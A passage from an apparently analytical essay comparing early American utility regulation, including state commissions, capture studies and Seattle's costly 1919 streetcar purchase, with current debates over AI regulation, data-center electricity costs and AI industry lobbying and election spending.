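Opponents of a new agency think existing institutions are sufficient. Tews (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Is a New Asset Class*, would rather speed up permits for power lines and leave electricity regulators to ensure that growth covers its own costs. That would help with electricity bills but would not address model safety. Congress had several narrower proposals before it in the fall of 2026, including the FRONTIER Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over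 AI regulation*.

### Who pays for data centers' electricity

The old state commissions already have some power over AI because they regulate the utilities that supply data centers. *The Hidden Regulators*, from New York University's research center CSMaP, describes them as increasingly influential in AI policy for this reason.

The central problem is that, under the revenue formula, households and other businesses may have to pay for equipment built for a data center that has closed. Suppose a utility spends $100 million on lines and substations for one data center and expects them to last 40 years. At an 8 percent return, it needs $10.5 million from customers in the first year. If the data center closes after five years, $87.5 million is still in the rate base.

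AEP Ohio, the utility serving Columbus, stopped accepting new data centers in March 2023, when it had requests for more than 30 gigawatts. The tariff that replaced the pause in 2025 requires data centers of 25 megawatts or more to sign 12-year contracts and pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it. AEP later cut its demand forecast to about 13 gigawatts. Knowledge Problem takes the cut as a sign that the utility exaggerated demand and discouraged investment. It could equally mean that the requests included many speculative projects, which the tariff was right to discourage.

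The contract protects other customers only partly, because $70 million of the $100 million in the example would still be in the rate base after 12 years. A utility can avoid this by making the data center pay for the equipment at the start. In October 2025, the Energy Department asked federal regulators for a rule along those lines. Under the proposal, customers of 20 megawatts or more would have paid the full cost of the network upgrades they required, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*.

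In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, ordered six regional grid operators to defend or revise their terms for large customers, defined as those with a peak above 50 megawatts, the law firm White & Case reports. In its order to PJM, the country's largest grid operator, FERC pointed to the lack of a standard agreement that would make large customers bear the cost and risk of upgrades, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026). FERC did not impose a single national rule because states have traditionally controlled how large customers connect, and such a rule would have tested the limits of federal power, according to E&E News' *FERC acts to force US markets to protect electricity ratepayers*. Cities and states had a similar argument about gas rates in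 1904.

In October, FERC approved transmission terms for large customers of Duke Energy Carolinas. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns* that Commissioner David Rosner called the new protections "meaningful, if imperfect" and consumer protection "inadequate across the country."

States went ahead with their own rules. A Florida law that took effect in July describes very large customers as a "disproportionate risk on the other ratepayers" and orders the state's commission to protect those ratepayers, according to a staff memo from the Florida Public Service Commission (2026). In November North Carolina's commission revised Duke's terms for data centers in the same orders that raised Duke's rates. EconoTimes' *North Carolina Approves Duke Rate Hikes, Revises Data Center Tariff* (2026) reports average increases over two years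 of 3.7 percent a year for one Duke company and 3.4 percent for the other. Data centers did not necessarily cause the increases, since a rate case covers all of a utility's costs.

West Virginia's regulators approved a $2.5 billion gas plant the same month. Consumer advocates had objected that the demand forecasts were doubtful and that customers would bear the risk, according to Utility Dive's *West Virginia greenlights $2.5B gas plant* (2026). Assuming an 8 percent return and a 40-year life, a plant at that price would add about $260 million to customers' bills in its first year, before fuel. The utility earns its return if the commission keeps the plant in the rate base, so Averch and Johnson would expect the utility to prefer the optimistic forecast.

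Even a commission that wants to divide the costs correctly will find it difficult. Howland (2026) reports in *Utilities should consider ‘taking a breather’ from rate cases* that Joseph Sullivan, vice chair of Minnesota's commission, worries that methods of assigning costs to data centers have become too complex. A substation built for a data center may also help a nearby town, and engineers can defend several ways of splitting its cost.

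These decisions have little effect on the price of AI. A 100-megawatt data center that runs constantly and pays $60 per megawatt-hour spends about $53 million a year on electricity, while its chips can cost $2 billion or more. Commissions have more influence over timing. The Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, now aims to decide on large connections within 90 days. It also offers service that it can interrupt for up to seven years while it builds the lines for a permanent supply, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). A developer whose chips are losing value may accept interruptions to start sooner.

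A developer can also avoid the commission by generating its own power. Tews reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are signing agreements for electricity that does not pass through the public grid. Utilities must serve everyone in their territory, but these companies can invest or withdraw as they like. When they leave the grid, fewer customers remain to pay for it. Utilities in Insull's time faced the same threat from factories that ran their own generators and sold the surplus to their neighbors. Massachusetts regulators helped the utilities by forbidding such plants to sell electricity across a street.

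## Evidence on capture, prices and investment under commissions

Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether commissions usually favored the utilities, as the Massachusetts regulators did. Some believe that utilities captured their regulators and used them to keep prices up. Others believe that commissions protected companies from greedy city politicians, which gave investors the confidence to invest. Both sides draw much of their evidence from the same census of electric companies, which the federal government took every five years from 1902 to 1937.

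### Rates with and without a commission

The economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland began the argument in 1962 with a paper called *What Can Regulators Regulate?* They found that neither electric rates nor profits were significantly lower in states with commissions than in states without them, and concluded that commissions had let utilities go on earning monopoly profits.

According to Lyon and Wilson, Friedland later found that the paper had mistakenly understated the effect of regulation on prices by a factor of about ten. Even the corrected effect was only marginally significant, so it could have been chance. But the paper is poor evidence that commissions did nothing, because its data are compatible with a sizable effect.

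In 1978 another economist, Gregg Jarrell, pointed out that cities still controlled utilities through franchises in states without commissions, so Stigler and Friedland had compared two kinds of regulation. Jarrell looked instead at which states created commissions before 1917 and what happened to their prices afterward. These states started with lower rates, but their rates then fell more slowly than those elsewhere, and their output also grew more slowly. One would expect this if companies under pressure from cities had sought a friendlier regulator, which Jarrell called capture.

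Electricity was getting cheaper everywhere in these years. According to Bradley's *The Origins of Political Electricity*, the national average price fell 41 percent, from 3.36 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1902 to 1.97 cents in 1917. Jarrell claims that customers in the early states missed part of that drop. But if better generators were bringing costs in every state toward the same level, the states with the lowest starting prices would have had the smallest declines under any regulator. Jarrell tried to control for other differences between states, which answers some of this objection, though perhaps not all of it.

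Bradley instead concludes from the national figures that competition was working and commissions were unnecessary. Some 45 companies had a legal right to sell electricity in Chicago in 1907, but that does not show that they actually competed. New technology was also cutting costs under every kind of control.

### Why states created commissions

Two later studies examined why some states created commissions before others. Both used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a state still without a commission will create one in a given year, and how that chance varies with conditions in the state. For example, Bradley's list of commission laws shows that 30 states had no commission at the start of 1913 and nine of them created one that year, so the hazard for 1913 was 30 percent.

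Christopher Knittel found in 2006 that states tended to adopt commission regulation early if their rates were low, their generating capacity was short and few of their homes had electricity. This suggests that legislators wanted more investment. Neufeld (2008), in *Corruption, Quasi-Rents, and the Regulation of Electric Utilities*, found that states with more generating capacity per person adopted it earlier. More capacity meant larger quasi-rents on investment already made, and so more for a city council to seize or a councilman to extort. Neufeld concluded that the data fit the protection of quasi-rents better than the pursuit of monopoly profits.

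Knittel links early commissions to a shortage of capacity, while Neufeld links them to an abundance. Both could be right, since a state with many factories might have a lot of generating capacity per person and still not enough to meet demand. But a theory is hard to refute if both shortage and abundance count as evidence for it.

Investors had good reason to expect better protection from a state commission than from a city. Once one power station served five towns, each town could gain by setting its own rate near running cost and leaving the other four to pay for the plant. A state commission could not shift the cost to neighbors in this way. It also regulated many companies, so mistreating one would alarm the rest. A 2005 study by Lyon and John Mayo found this reaction in the 1980s. When regulators refused to let some utilities recover the full cost of nuclear plants, other owners of nuclear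 plants in the same state cut back their investment.

But Knittel and Neufeld studied why legislators created commissions. The commissions may have turned out differently from what those legislators expected.

### Why investment is a better test than price

Prices can't settle the dispute, because both theories predict higher prices under a commission. Suppose a town council holds the price of electricity at 5 cents. Under one theory, 5 cents covers all the company's costs, but the company wins over the new state commission and gets 7 cents. Customers buy less, so the company needs less plant. Under the other, 5 cents is too little to repay the cost of a new generator, so the company has stopped building and turns new customers away. The commission allows 6 cents, and the company builds the generator and connects them. The price rises in both cases, but only in the second does the company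 end up with more capacity than it would have had under the council.

Lyon and Wilson argue that a more generous return leads a regulated company to build less, a result that the economists William Baumol and Alvin Klevorick proved in 1970 and called counterintuitive. Lyon and Wilson use this result to defend the test against the Averch–Johnson argument, which suggests that a company with a friendly commission might build more because it profits from every dollar it invests.

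Suppose, for example, that the return a power company can earn starts at 20 percent and falls by one percentage point for each $1 million it invests in plant, because it has to cut its price to sell the extra power. Its investors require a return of 6 percent.

| Limit on the return | Plant the company builds | Profit above what investors require |
|---|---|---|
| 8 percent | $12 million | $240,000 a year |
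| 10 percent | $10 million | $400,000 a year |
| None | $7 million | $490,000 a year |

If investors require a 6 percent return and the commission allows 8 percent, the company earns two extra points on every dollar it invests, so it keeps building until it can no longer earn the allowed return. If it persuades the commission to allow 10 percent, it reaches that point sooner. A strict commission therefore gets more plant built than a lenient one, as long as the allowed return stays above what investors require.

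### Generating capacity from 1902 to 1937

Lyon and Wilson applied the test to the census data. For each state, they calculated how much private companies' generating capacity grew between one census and the next, as a share of the capacity at the start. A state that went from 100 to 220 megawatts in five years had growth of 120 percent, which was about average for states without state regulation. Their model was roughly

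growth = δD + controls + year effect + state effect + error

D is 1 if the state's commission law is at least three years old and 0 otherwise, so δ is the change in growth associated with having a commission. The controls are growth in urban population and manufacturing, how heavily companies used their existing plant, and how much capacity they had per city resident. The year effect removes nationwide shocks such as the Depression. The state effect removes lasting differences between states, so the model mostly compares each state with itself before and after its commission.

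The estimate of δ from 293 observations was −0.46, meaning that growth over five years was 46 percentage points lower under a commission. This is a drop of 38 percent relative to average growth of 120 percent, although Lyon and Wilson call it almost half.

They also tried other versions of the model. The next table gives the effect for a state with average urban growth, calculated from their coefficients.

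| Version of the model | Without state effects | With state effects |
|---|---|---|
| Same effect in every state | −6 points | −46 points |
| Effect varies with urban growth | −13 points | −50 points |
| Also includes the previous period's growth | −8 points | −51 points |

Correcting the last figure for a known bias in such models changes it to −47. The effect was strongest where cities were growing fastest. Using the version of the model in which state effects vary with urban growth, Lyon and Wilson estimate that the average regulated state would have had 75 percent more capacity in 1937 without state regulation. Their estimate is 195 percent for fast-growing California and 2 percent for slow-growing New Hampshire. They conclude that the utilities had captured their commissions. Knowledge Problem's *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation* calls the pattern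 fairly consistent but notes the limits of the data.

### How much weight the estimate can bear

No version of the model predicts more investment under a commission for an average state, which counts against the view that commissions reassured investors. The size of the effect is much less certain. The 95 percent range around the main estimate runs from a drop of 93 points to no change. The simplest version, which omits state effects, gives a range from a drop of 32 points to a rise of 20. Lyon and Wilson say this version lets them reject the idea that commissions encouraged building, but its range includes a modest increase.

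The large estimates all depend on including state effects. Statistical tests favored including them, and the states certainly differed in ways the census did not record. But state effects compare each state with itself, and a state's years under a commission always come after its years without one. Growth also slowed everywhere as the industry matured. The year effects and the control for existing capacity should remove most of the effect of this slowdown, but any part they miss will be wrongly attributed to the commissions.

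There were also few states left without a working commission to compare with. By Bradley's dates, and with the three-year delay, five states had one at the 1912 census and 30 had one by 1917. Just over half the states therefore gained one between those two censuses, a period in which the First World War began. By 1927 only ten states still lacked one, including Arkansas, Mississippi and South Dakota, which are poor comparisons for New York.

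The dates are uncertain. Lyon and Wilson put Michigan's law in 1909, while Bradley's list has 1919. The three-year delay is an assumption from earlier studies, though it also fit the data best. Other delays gave the same general result, but the size and precision of the effect changed. Because growth over five years ranged from −61 percent to 820 percent, Lyon and Wilson also checked whether a few extreme states accounted for the result. They replaced the highest and lowest tenth of values with more moderate ones, and the effect of regulation remained negative and significant.

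The figure of 75 percent deserves particular caution. In the model, a state that falls behind builds faster later on. Having 10 percent less capacity per city resident adds about 12 points to growth over the next five years. The gap therefore stops widening once this catching up cancels the 50-point effect of regulation, which happens when

capacity without regulation ÷ capacity with regulation = e^(0.50 / 1.146) ≈ 1.55

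The 1.146 is the model's coefficient on existing capacity. This rough calculation gives 55 percent more capacity without regulation. It ignores the details of particular states and years, but it suggests treating 75 percent as an order of magnitude. The California estimate is even harder to believe, because it implies nearly three times as much private generating plant in the middle of the Depression, and it isn't obvious who would have bought the power.

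Lower investment might also reflect greater efficiency. A company that serves many towns from one system needs less generating capacity than separate companies would, because demand peaks at different hours in different towns. If a statewide commission made such systems easier to build, capacity could grow more slowly without causing shortages. Lyon and Wilson offer a partial answer: growth in output slowed as well. They acknowledge that this finding is somewhat at odds with a 2002 study by William Hausman and Neufeld.

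In the raw averages, city-owned plants, like private ones, grew more slowly in states with commissions. A private company that had captured its regulator might have used that influence to hold back public rivals, but something unrelated to capture could also have slowed both kinds of plant.

Jarrell also found in 1979 that the book value of utilities' assets was unusually high under state regulation. He thought the companies had persuaded commissions to revalue their existing assets, which raises the allowed return under the usual rate formula. Lyon and Wilson point out that such revaluations could have made companies appear to be investing heavily while they were building less.

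### Early success and later decline

Troesken has a better opinion of the early commissions. Studies of the years from 1915 to 1940, including Troesken's own, found that the commissions kept rates well below monopoly levels but not so low as to confiscate the companies' property. Lyon and Wilson's data cover much of the same period, but both findings can be true. For example, a city might have set a rate of 5 cents where the commission allowed 6 and an unregulated company would have charged 8. Customers would then have paid 2 cents less than without regulation but 1 cent more than under the city. Whether that counts as capture depends on whether the city's 5 cents would have paid for new plant.

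The commissions also began as a compromise. In 1905 an official of Chicago's People's Gas Light and Coke Company asked the Illinois legislature for a state commission, saying the company did not want to be "at the mercy of the city." Troesken thinks the utilities would have preferred no rate regulation. Consumers and city governments also helped shape the new laws, and in 1913 the Illinois General Assembly described the state's duty as protecting citizens from unjust charges and investors from confiscation.

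In Troesken's account, the compromise then decayed. A study of electric companies in 1962 found that state regulation held rates only 3 percent below monopoly levels. Another, covering 1969 to 1974, found that commissions cut rates significantly in a few states but not in others. Troesken explains the decline partly by "bureaucratic drift," in which later officials abandon the bargain that the legislature made when it created their agency. One historian has argued that farmers, rather than the railroads, captured the federal railroad commission in the early twentieth century.

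This is part of Troesken's larger thesis that every way of controlling utilities has its own form of corruption, which worsens until voters lose patience. He takes the idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that interest groups gradually entrench themselves in any stable set of institutions and slow the economy down. On this view, occasional upheaval is healthy, whichever direction it takes. American utilities did return almost to where they had started when Congress began reopening parts of the electricity business to competition in 1978.

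Troesken makes two good arguments against the obvious rival explanation, changing technology. First, gas and water went through similar changes of control without a similar change in technology. Second, when cheaper methods of making gas brought in new competitors in the 1880s, the long-run result was more regulation. Changing ideology is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because Congress deregulated airlines, trucking and railroads at about the same time as electricity.

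The evidence for decay is weaker than the thesis suggests. Troesken lists Stigler and Friedland's study among those that made economists pessimistic about late twentieth-century regulation, but its data came from the early commissions. The rest of the comparison is between early studies and later ones that used different methods. The argument could also be circular if it uses the end of a system as proof that its corruption had become intolerable.

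Even if Troesken is right, the choice of system matters because some last much longer than others. Direct rate-setting by cities flourished for about a decade. State commissions operated for seventy years before Congress began to reduce their authority, and they still set electric rates in much of the country.

### AI companies that ask for regulation

Congress has not created an AI regulator, so nobody can show that the industry has captured one. There is plenty of evidence that AI companies are trying to influence Congress, but this doesn't establish capture, because a company can spend heavily and lose, or get what it wants because it is right. The bribes that utilities paid for franchises, and the publicity campaigns that a federal inquiry later uncovered, were likewise evidence of influence. Lyon and Wilson were looking for capture, so they measured what happened to generating capacity.

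In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill on the safety of frontier models. According to Politico's account, quoted by Merchant in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Merchant calls the bill a bad joke. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

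The bill would give the government a power but also limit it. Anthropic has an interest in the limit, because the Commerce Department had made it suspend access to its newest models that June without any such test. People's Gas similarly asked for a commission in 1905 because it feared the city council more. Anthropic's interest doesn't make the bill a bad one. Insull's argument that protection would lower interest costs was self-serving but reasonable. Congress has to decide whether $1 billion and 50 people are the right thresholds, and whether officials could prove that a risk was imminent before it was too late.

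AI companies have also asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The suspicion is understandable, because an agreement among rivals to slow down looks much like a cartel's agreement to produce less. But the legal problem is real. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers who share safety information directly risk an antitrust investigation. Ball proposes a trusted go-between, a role that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already partly fills. A go-between may be enough for sharing test results, but an agreement on how fast to release new models would be far more serious, and a government that allowed one would need to supervise it.

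Lyon and Wilson's test does not work for AI safety regulation. They could treat slower building as a bad sign because more electricity was plainly useful. A safety regulator might slow AI development on purpose, so lower investment could mean either that the regulator was doing its job or that it was protecting the leading companies from newcomers.

### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

OpenAI spent a record $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly double its earlier level, and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending, to $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, reports that by the second quarter Anthropic alone was spending more than Nvidia. Older companies still spend more. Meta spent $5.9 million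 on lobbying in the third quarter alone, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* links that quarter's industry-wide surge to bipartisan criticism and the prospect of regulation.

These sums are small for companies with billions in revenue, so they are a poor measure of the companies' influence. But they show that the companies now expect the federal government to make decisions that matter to them.

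Far more money went into the elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, and to groups that do not disclose their donors. Not all of it was spent on individual races. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a count of $79 million spent across 68 House and Senate seats.

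The AI industry is also divided. The largest political network, Leading the Future, wants light national rules that override state laws. Its main donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* puts spending on candidates through November 11 at $36.0 million for lighter regulation and $26.8 million for stronger. Leading the Future's effort to override state laws has a precedent in the utilities' effort to escape city regulation. Public First has no clear counterpart among the utilities, which disagreed about state regulation but all feared public ownership.

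Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. The two networks, Public First and Leading the Future, spent $21.3 million on his candidacy, or 42 percent of their primary spending, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Public First spent almost twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him, and he lost. But Leading the Future did not defeat the policy, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

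After that, the networks mostly avoided close contests. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election races by late October. The biggest exception was the $4.8 million that groups linked to Leading the Future spent on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham's opponent used the nickname "Data Center Darline" and won. In *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, Rouhandeh (2026) had described the spending on Graham as coming from an industry desperate to keep its allies. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) found that the groups favoring faster AI development struggled to turn money into victories.

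The money may still have had effects that a count of wins and losses would miss. A donor who supports candidates in safe seats may be paying for access to them after the election. Leading the Future also finished with just over $20 million in the bank, and a legislator who saw what happened to Bores may hesitate to sponsor a similar law. The next Congress would provide better evidence if members who received the money changed their positions on AI bills and similar members who received none did not.

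*A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes the role of AI money in politics as corruption. Troesken's definition of corruption requires an illicit sale, so legal campaign spending qualifies only if a politician sells a decision in return, as the San Francisco supervisors of 1906 did. Schneier and Sanders's claim about public opinion is better supported. They cite an October survey in which 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted stricter AI regulation. If Congress passes weak rules or none despite this support, that would be a reason to suspect the industry's influence, though not proof of it.

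### A central regulator as a target

Ball argues that a central AI regulator would attract pressure from far more groups than the AI industry. Lawyers, doctors, teachers, banks and media companies all have reason to fear competition from AI. Any of them could ask the agency for rules that protect their work, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review whatever an AI system produces. An electricity commission had no such problem on this scale, because few people lost their jobs to cheaper power. (Gas companies did lose their lighting business to it.)

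Regulators can be captured without bribes. Ball expects them to defer to the companies they oversee because the companies know more about the technology. Lyon and Wilson describe the same imbalance in the early commissions, which had to judge complicated accounts from companies that could afford the best lawyers and accountants. The usual safeguards are to bar regulators from industry jobs for some years after they leave office and to restrict private meetings. For AI, the employment ban could backfire because few people understand frontier models well, and many of them would refuse a government job that kept them out of their field afterward.

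Ball would let several private bodies certify developers under government supervision. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. With several certifiers, no single office would be worth capturing. But a developer that can choose its certifier will be tempted to choose a lenient one, and the certifiers will know it. Ball's safeguards against this race to the bottom would depend on the government agency that authorizes the certifiers, so that agency would become the target for capture. Ball also wants legislatures, not regulators, to settle conflicts between AI and the professions, though the industry has been directing its election money to legislatures.

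Researchers will find it harder to detect capture in AI than in electricity. Economists could compare states because an electric company's plant and customers were mostly in one state. An AI developer sells the same model across the country, so California's rules may change what people in Texas get. If a law covered only models above a certain size, researchers could instead compare developers just above the threshold with those just below it. However, there are only about five developers at the American frontier, and they could adjust their models to stay under the threshold. An agency could make capture easier to detect by publishing how long each approval took, what it cost the applicant and why any application failed. If small developers waited longer than large ones for approval of models that posed similar risks, that would be evidence of capture, or at least of rules that had the same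 effect.

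## Public purchase of the company

A city that owned its streetcar company didn't have to worry about the company capturing its regulator. It could set the fares and keep any monopoly profit. But it had to buy the company first, and a bad purchase could hurt riders for longer than a weak commission could. Seattle bought its streetcars in 1919 with 20-year bonds, and the system went bankrupt before the bonds came due.

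### How a city took over a company

American cities can do only what their states allow, so a city needed its state's permission to take over a company. Ohio did not let Cleveland own streetcars, so Tom Johnson settled for a lease in 1908. Washington State let its cities buy street railways, but voters had to approve any purchase that created a general debt, which taxpayers would have to repay.

Engineers could then value the company by estimating the cost of rebuilding the track and cars and subtracting wear, or accountants could start from its profits. *The Valuation of Public Service*, an engineering paper of the period, reports that many appraisals of waterworks and lighting plants served to set a sale price when a franchise expired. Neither method gives a single answer. If investors want a 6 percent return, a streetcar company that will make a yearly profit of $900,000 is worth $15 million,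 and one that will make $300,000 is worth $5 million. The value depends on forecasts of wages, fares and ridership, which the buyer and seller have opposite reasons to skew.

Few cities had enough cash to buy a utility, so they issued bonds. Some bonds were backed by property taxes. Others, called revenue bonds, paid investors only from the utility's income. Revenue bonds protected taxpayers, but any shortfall had to be covered by raising fares or cutting wages or service. After the sale, the city usually kept the same workers and equipment and had to run the business.

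### One buyer and one seller

When a city wants to buy its water company's mains, it is the only possible buyer and the company is the only possible seller, which economists call a bilateral monopoly. Suppose the company is worth $4 million to its owners and $7 million to the city. Any price in between leaves both sides better off, but there are no rival bids to show which price is fair. Each side can also try to shift the range. The city can cut the company's rates or raise its taxes until the business is worth only $2 million to its owners. The company can put off repairs and refuse to build extensions until the city will pay more to take over.

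A city and a company could agree on a purchase formula in the original franchise, as Cleveland and its streetcar company did in 1910. But Troesken finds that the two sides could rarely anticipate every contingency, and that courts would not allow some of the terms that might have helped. In the early twentieth century, about a third of cities' attempts to take over private water companies ended in litigation, though some of those lawsuits may have been about legal power rather than price.

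Similar quarrels help explain why cities wanted to buy. Troesken (2003), in *Municipalizing American Waterworks, 1897–1915*, looked at which companies that were private in 1897 later came under city ownership. After allowing for their rates, water quality and finances, he found evidence that difficulty in contracting with private companies led to takeovers. Masten (2011), in *Public Utility Ownership in 19th-Century America*, also linked city ownership of waterworks to disputes over extensions and improvements.

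### Seattle's $15 million streetcars

Most of Seattle's streetcars belonged to a utility trust, the Puget Sound Traction, Light and Power Company, which the Boston firm Stone & Webster controlled. In 1918 some 40,000 people worked in the city's shipyards, and most commuted by streetcar, according to Post Alley's *Seattle was a Streetcar City. Then it Wasn’t. Here’s What Happened*. The streetcar workers wanted a large raise and threatened to leave for the shipyards. Puget said it could afford the raise only if the fare rose to six or seven cents, but state law capped fares at a nickel on private lines, though not on city-owned ones.

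Federal officials warned that the shipyards would get no more contracts if the streetcars could not get workers there. Mayor Ole Hanson agreed to buy the system for $15 million and promised that fares alone would pay for it within twenty years. The nickel law made the lines worth less to Puget than to the city, which should have let Seattle bargain harder, but Hanson was negotiating in a wartime emergency. Voters endorsed the purchase by three to one on November 5, 1918. The sale went ahead even though the war ended six days later.

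State engineers and the accountants the city had hired thought the price was fair. The city's own accountant, Isaac Comeaux, thought it was far too high and secretly gave his figures to a councilman, Oliver Erickson. Erickson had long championed public ownership but opposed this purchase. He put the value at close to $5 million, according to the Seattle Municipal Archives' *Municipal Street Railway System Annual Reports*, and warned that automobiles might turn the streetcars into a costly burden. A later mayor investigated rumors that councilmen had taken bribes to vote for the deal, but nobody proved them.

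According to *Thomson's manual of Pacific Northwest finance*, the bonds paid 5 percent interest, and from March 1922 the city also had to repay about $833,000 of principal each year. SNAC's archival guide, *Seattle Municipal Street Railway*, gives $833,000 as the whole annual payment, but that leaves out the interest. The table compares the yearly charge with what Seattle would have owed on the same terms at Erickson's price.

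| Year ending in March | Charge at $15 million | Charge at $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | $750,000 | $250,000 |
| 1922 | $1,583,000 | $528,000 |
| 1925 | $1,458,000 | $486,000 |
| 1929 | $1,292,000 | $431,000 |
| All ten years, 1920–1929 | $13.0 million | $4.3 million |

Over the first ten years, the higher price cost Seattle an extra $8.7 million.

### The court and the general fund

The bondholders had first claim on every fare, ahead of wages and repairs. A taxpayer named F. A. Twichell sued to stop the purchase, arguing among other things that it would create an unlawful debt. In *Twichell v. City of Seattle* (1919), a majority of the Washington Supreme Court accepted the council's judgment that fares would cover both the bonds and the running costs. Seattle already owned a short streetcar line, so the purchase counted as an addition to an existing system and did not need a public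 vote. Two judges dissented, saying they thought the council was hiding a plan to run the streetcars on tax money.

The council's forecast proved wrong within two years. By November 1920 the city had overdrawn the streetcar fund by more than half a million dollars to pay interest on the bonds. In December it borrowed $83,000 from the general fund, which held tax money, and took nearly a year to repay it. Taxpayers sued again, and in *Asia v. City of Seattle* (1922) a majority of the Washington Supreme Court barred the city from using general funds for the streetcars unless voters approved. The November 1918 vote did not count as approval because voters had not been asked whether taxpayers should cover losses.

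The ruling hurt the system later, when riders left and the system had no other source of money. SNAC's guide overstates the effect by calling this the decision that doomed the system. The city had raised the fare in 1920 from a nickel to three rides for a quarter, and Justice Mark Fullerton, who dissented, pointed out that the higher fare was now covering the system's bills. The city made every bond payment until 1930.

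In 1929 Seattle still owed $8.3 million. The streetcars' superintendent, George Avery, said fares could not cover the rest and asked for a property tax of $2.50 per $1,000 of assessed value, but established opinion opposed tax support for transit. Puget agreed to postpone the principal due in 1930 and 1931. By 1936 the system was taking in about $11,000 a day, or $4 million a year, but it had run up a $4 million deficit, and about half of the original principal was still unpaid. At one point Mayor John Dore seized the nickels and dimes from the fare boxes to pay the workers, according to HistoryLink, a website on Washington State history.

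In March 1937 voters rejected a $12.5 million plan to pay off Puget at 56 cents on the dollar and replace the streetcars with buses. The next year the system went bankrupt, and Puget accepted $3.25 million, or 36 cents on the dollar. At 56 cents the same claim would have cost about $5.1 million, so rejecting the plan saved the city nearly $2 million. Altogether Puget received roughly $10 million of its $15 million price, still twice Erickson's valuation, plus interest.

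The money came from a 1939 loan by the federal Reconstruction Finance Corporation, as city records in the Seattle Municipal Archives' *Municipal Transportation System Revenue Bonds* confirm. HistoryLink's account mistakenly names the lender as the Resolution Trust Corporation, which Congress didn't create until 1989. Kershner (2019), in *Trackless Trolleys in Seattle*, puts the loan at $10.2 million, of which $5.7 million bought a new system of 102 gasoline buses and 235 electric buses powered by overhead wires. The last streetcar ran on April 13, 1941.

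### Detroit, San Francisco and Toronto

James Couzens ran for mayor of Detroit on a promise to buy out the Detroit United Railway. In April 1919 voters rejected a purchase at $31.5 million. Couzens then persuaded them to approve $15 million in bonds for a rival city system, which opened in February 1921 with two lines and sixteen cars. The city's leverage grew after that, according to Detroit Transit History's *The Pre-D.S.R. Years*. Some of the company's most important franchises had already expired, and more would expire in 1924. In November 1921 voters gave the city power to make the company tear up its track whenever a franchise ran out. The company sold its city lines the following spring for $19.85 million.

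Gibbons reported in *273 Miles of Track Taken Over by Town*, a newspaper article from May 1922, that Couzens had offered that price or nothing. The price leaves out the cost of the rival lines, so it makes the bargain look better than it was. Together, the $15 million in bonds and the purchase price come to $34.85 million, more than the offer voters had rejected. For the extra money, Detroit also got about 60 miles of new track and several hundred new cars.

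A comparison with Detroit makes Seattle's price harder to judge. Both cities paid about $73,000 per mile of track, but Seattle's price came to about $31,000 per passenger car and Detroit's to about $21,000. Detroit therefore got more cars per mile, which suggests that its lines were busier. Detroit's price also covered two power stations, while Seattle had to keep buying electricity from the company that had sold it the streetcars. Seattle probably overpaid, though perhaps by less than Erickson thought.

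San Francisco started smaller, with a single streetcar line. When the franchise for the Geary Street line expired, the city rebuilt the line with about $2 million in bonds and began running it in December 1912. It then extended its own lines, and landowners who stood to gain from a new streetcar tunnel under Twin Peaks paid for much of the tunnel through a special charge on their property. The city did not buy its large private competitor until 1944, for $7.5 million.

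Toronto waited until its private streetcar company's franchise ended in August 1921 to buy the company. The company had refused to serve newly annexed districts, so the city was already running lines there at a two-cent fare, according to Transit Toronto. The City of Toronto's *Consolidation* puts the price of the private company and the other predecessor lines at $11,483,500 and describes many of the wooden cars as obsolete and unsafe. A new public commission bought several hundred steel cars. It spent about $50 million buying, modernizing and extending the system, most of it by 1923, so the purchase accounted for less than a quarter of the total.

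| City | Price | Fare after takeover | Extensions and finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 1912 | About $2 million to build the first line | 5 cents | New lines and a tunnel; bought its competitor in 1944 |
| Seattle, 1919 | $15 million | 5 cents, then three rides for 25 cents | Little money for upkeep; bankrupt in 1938 |
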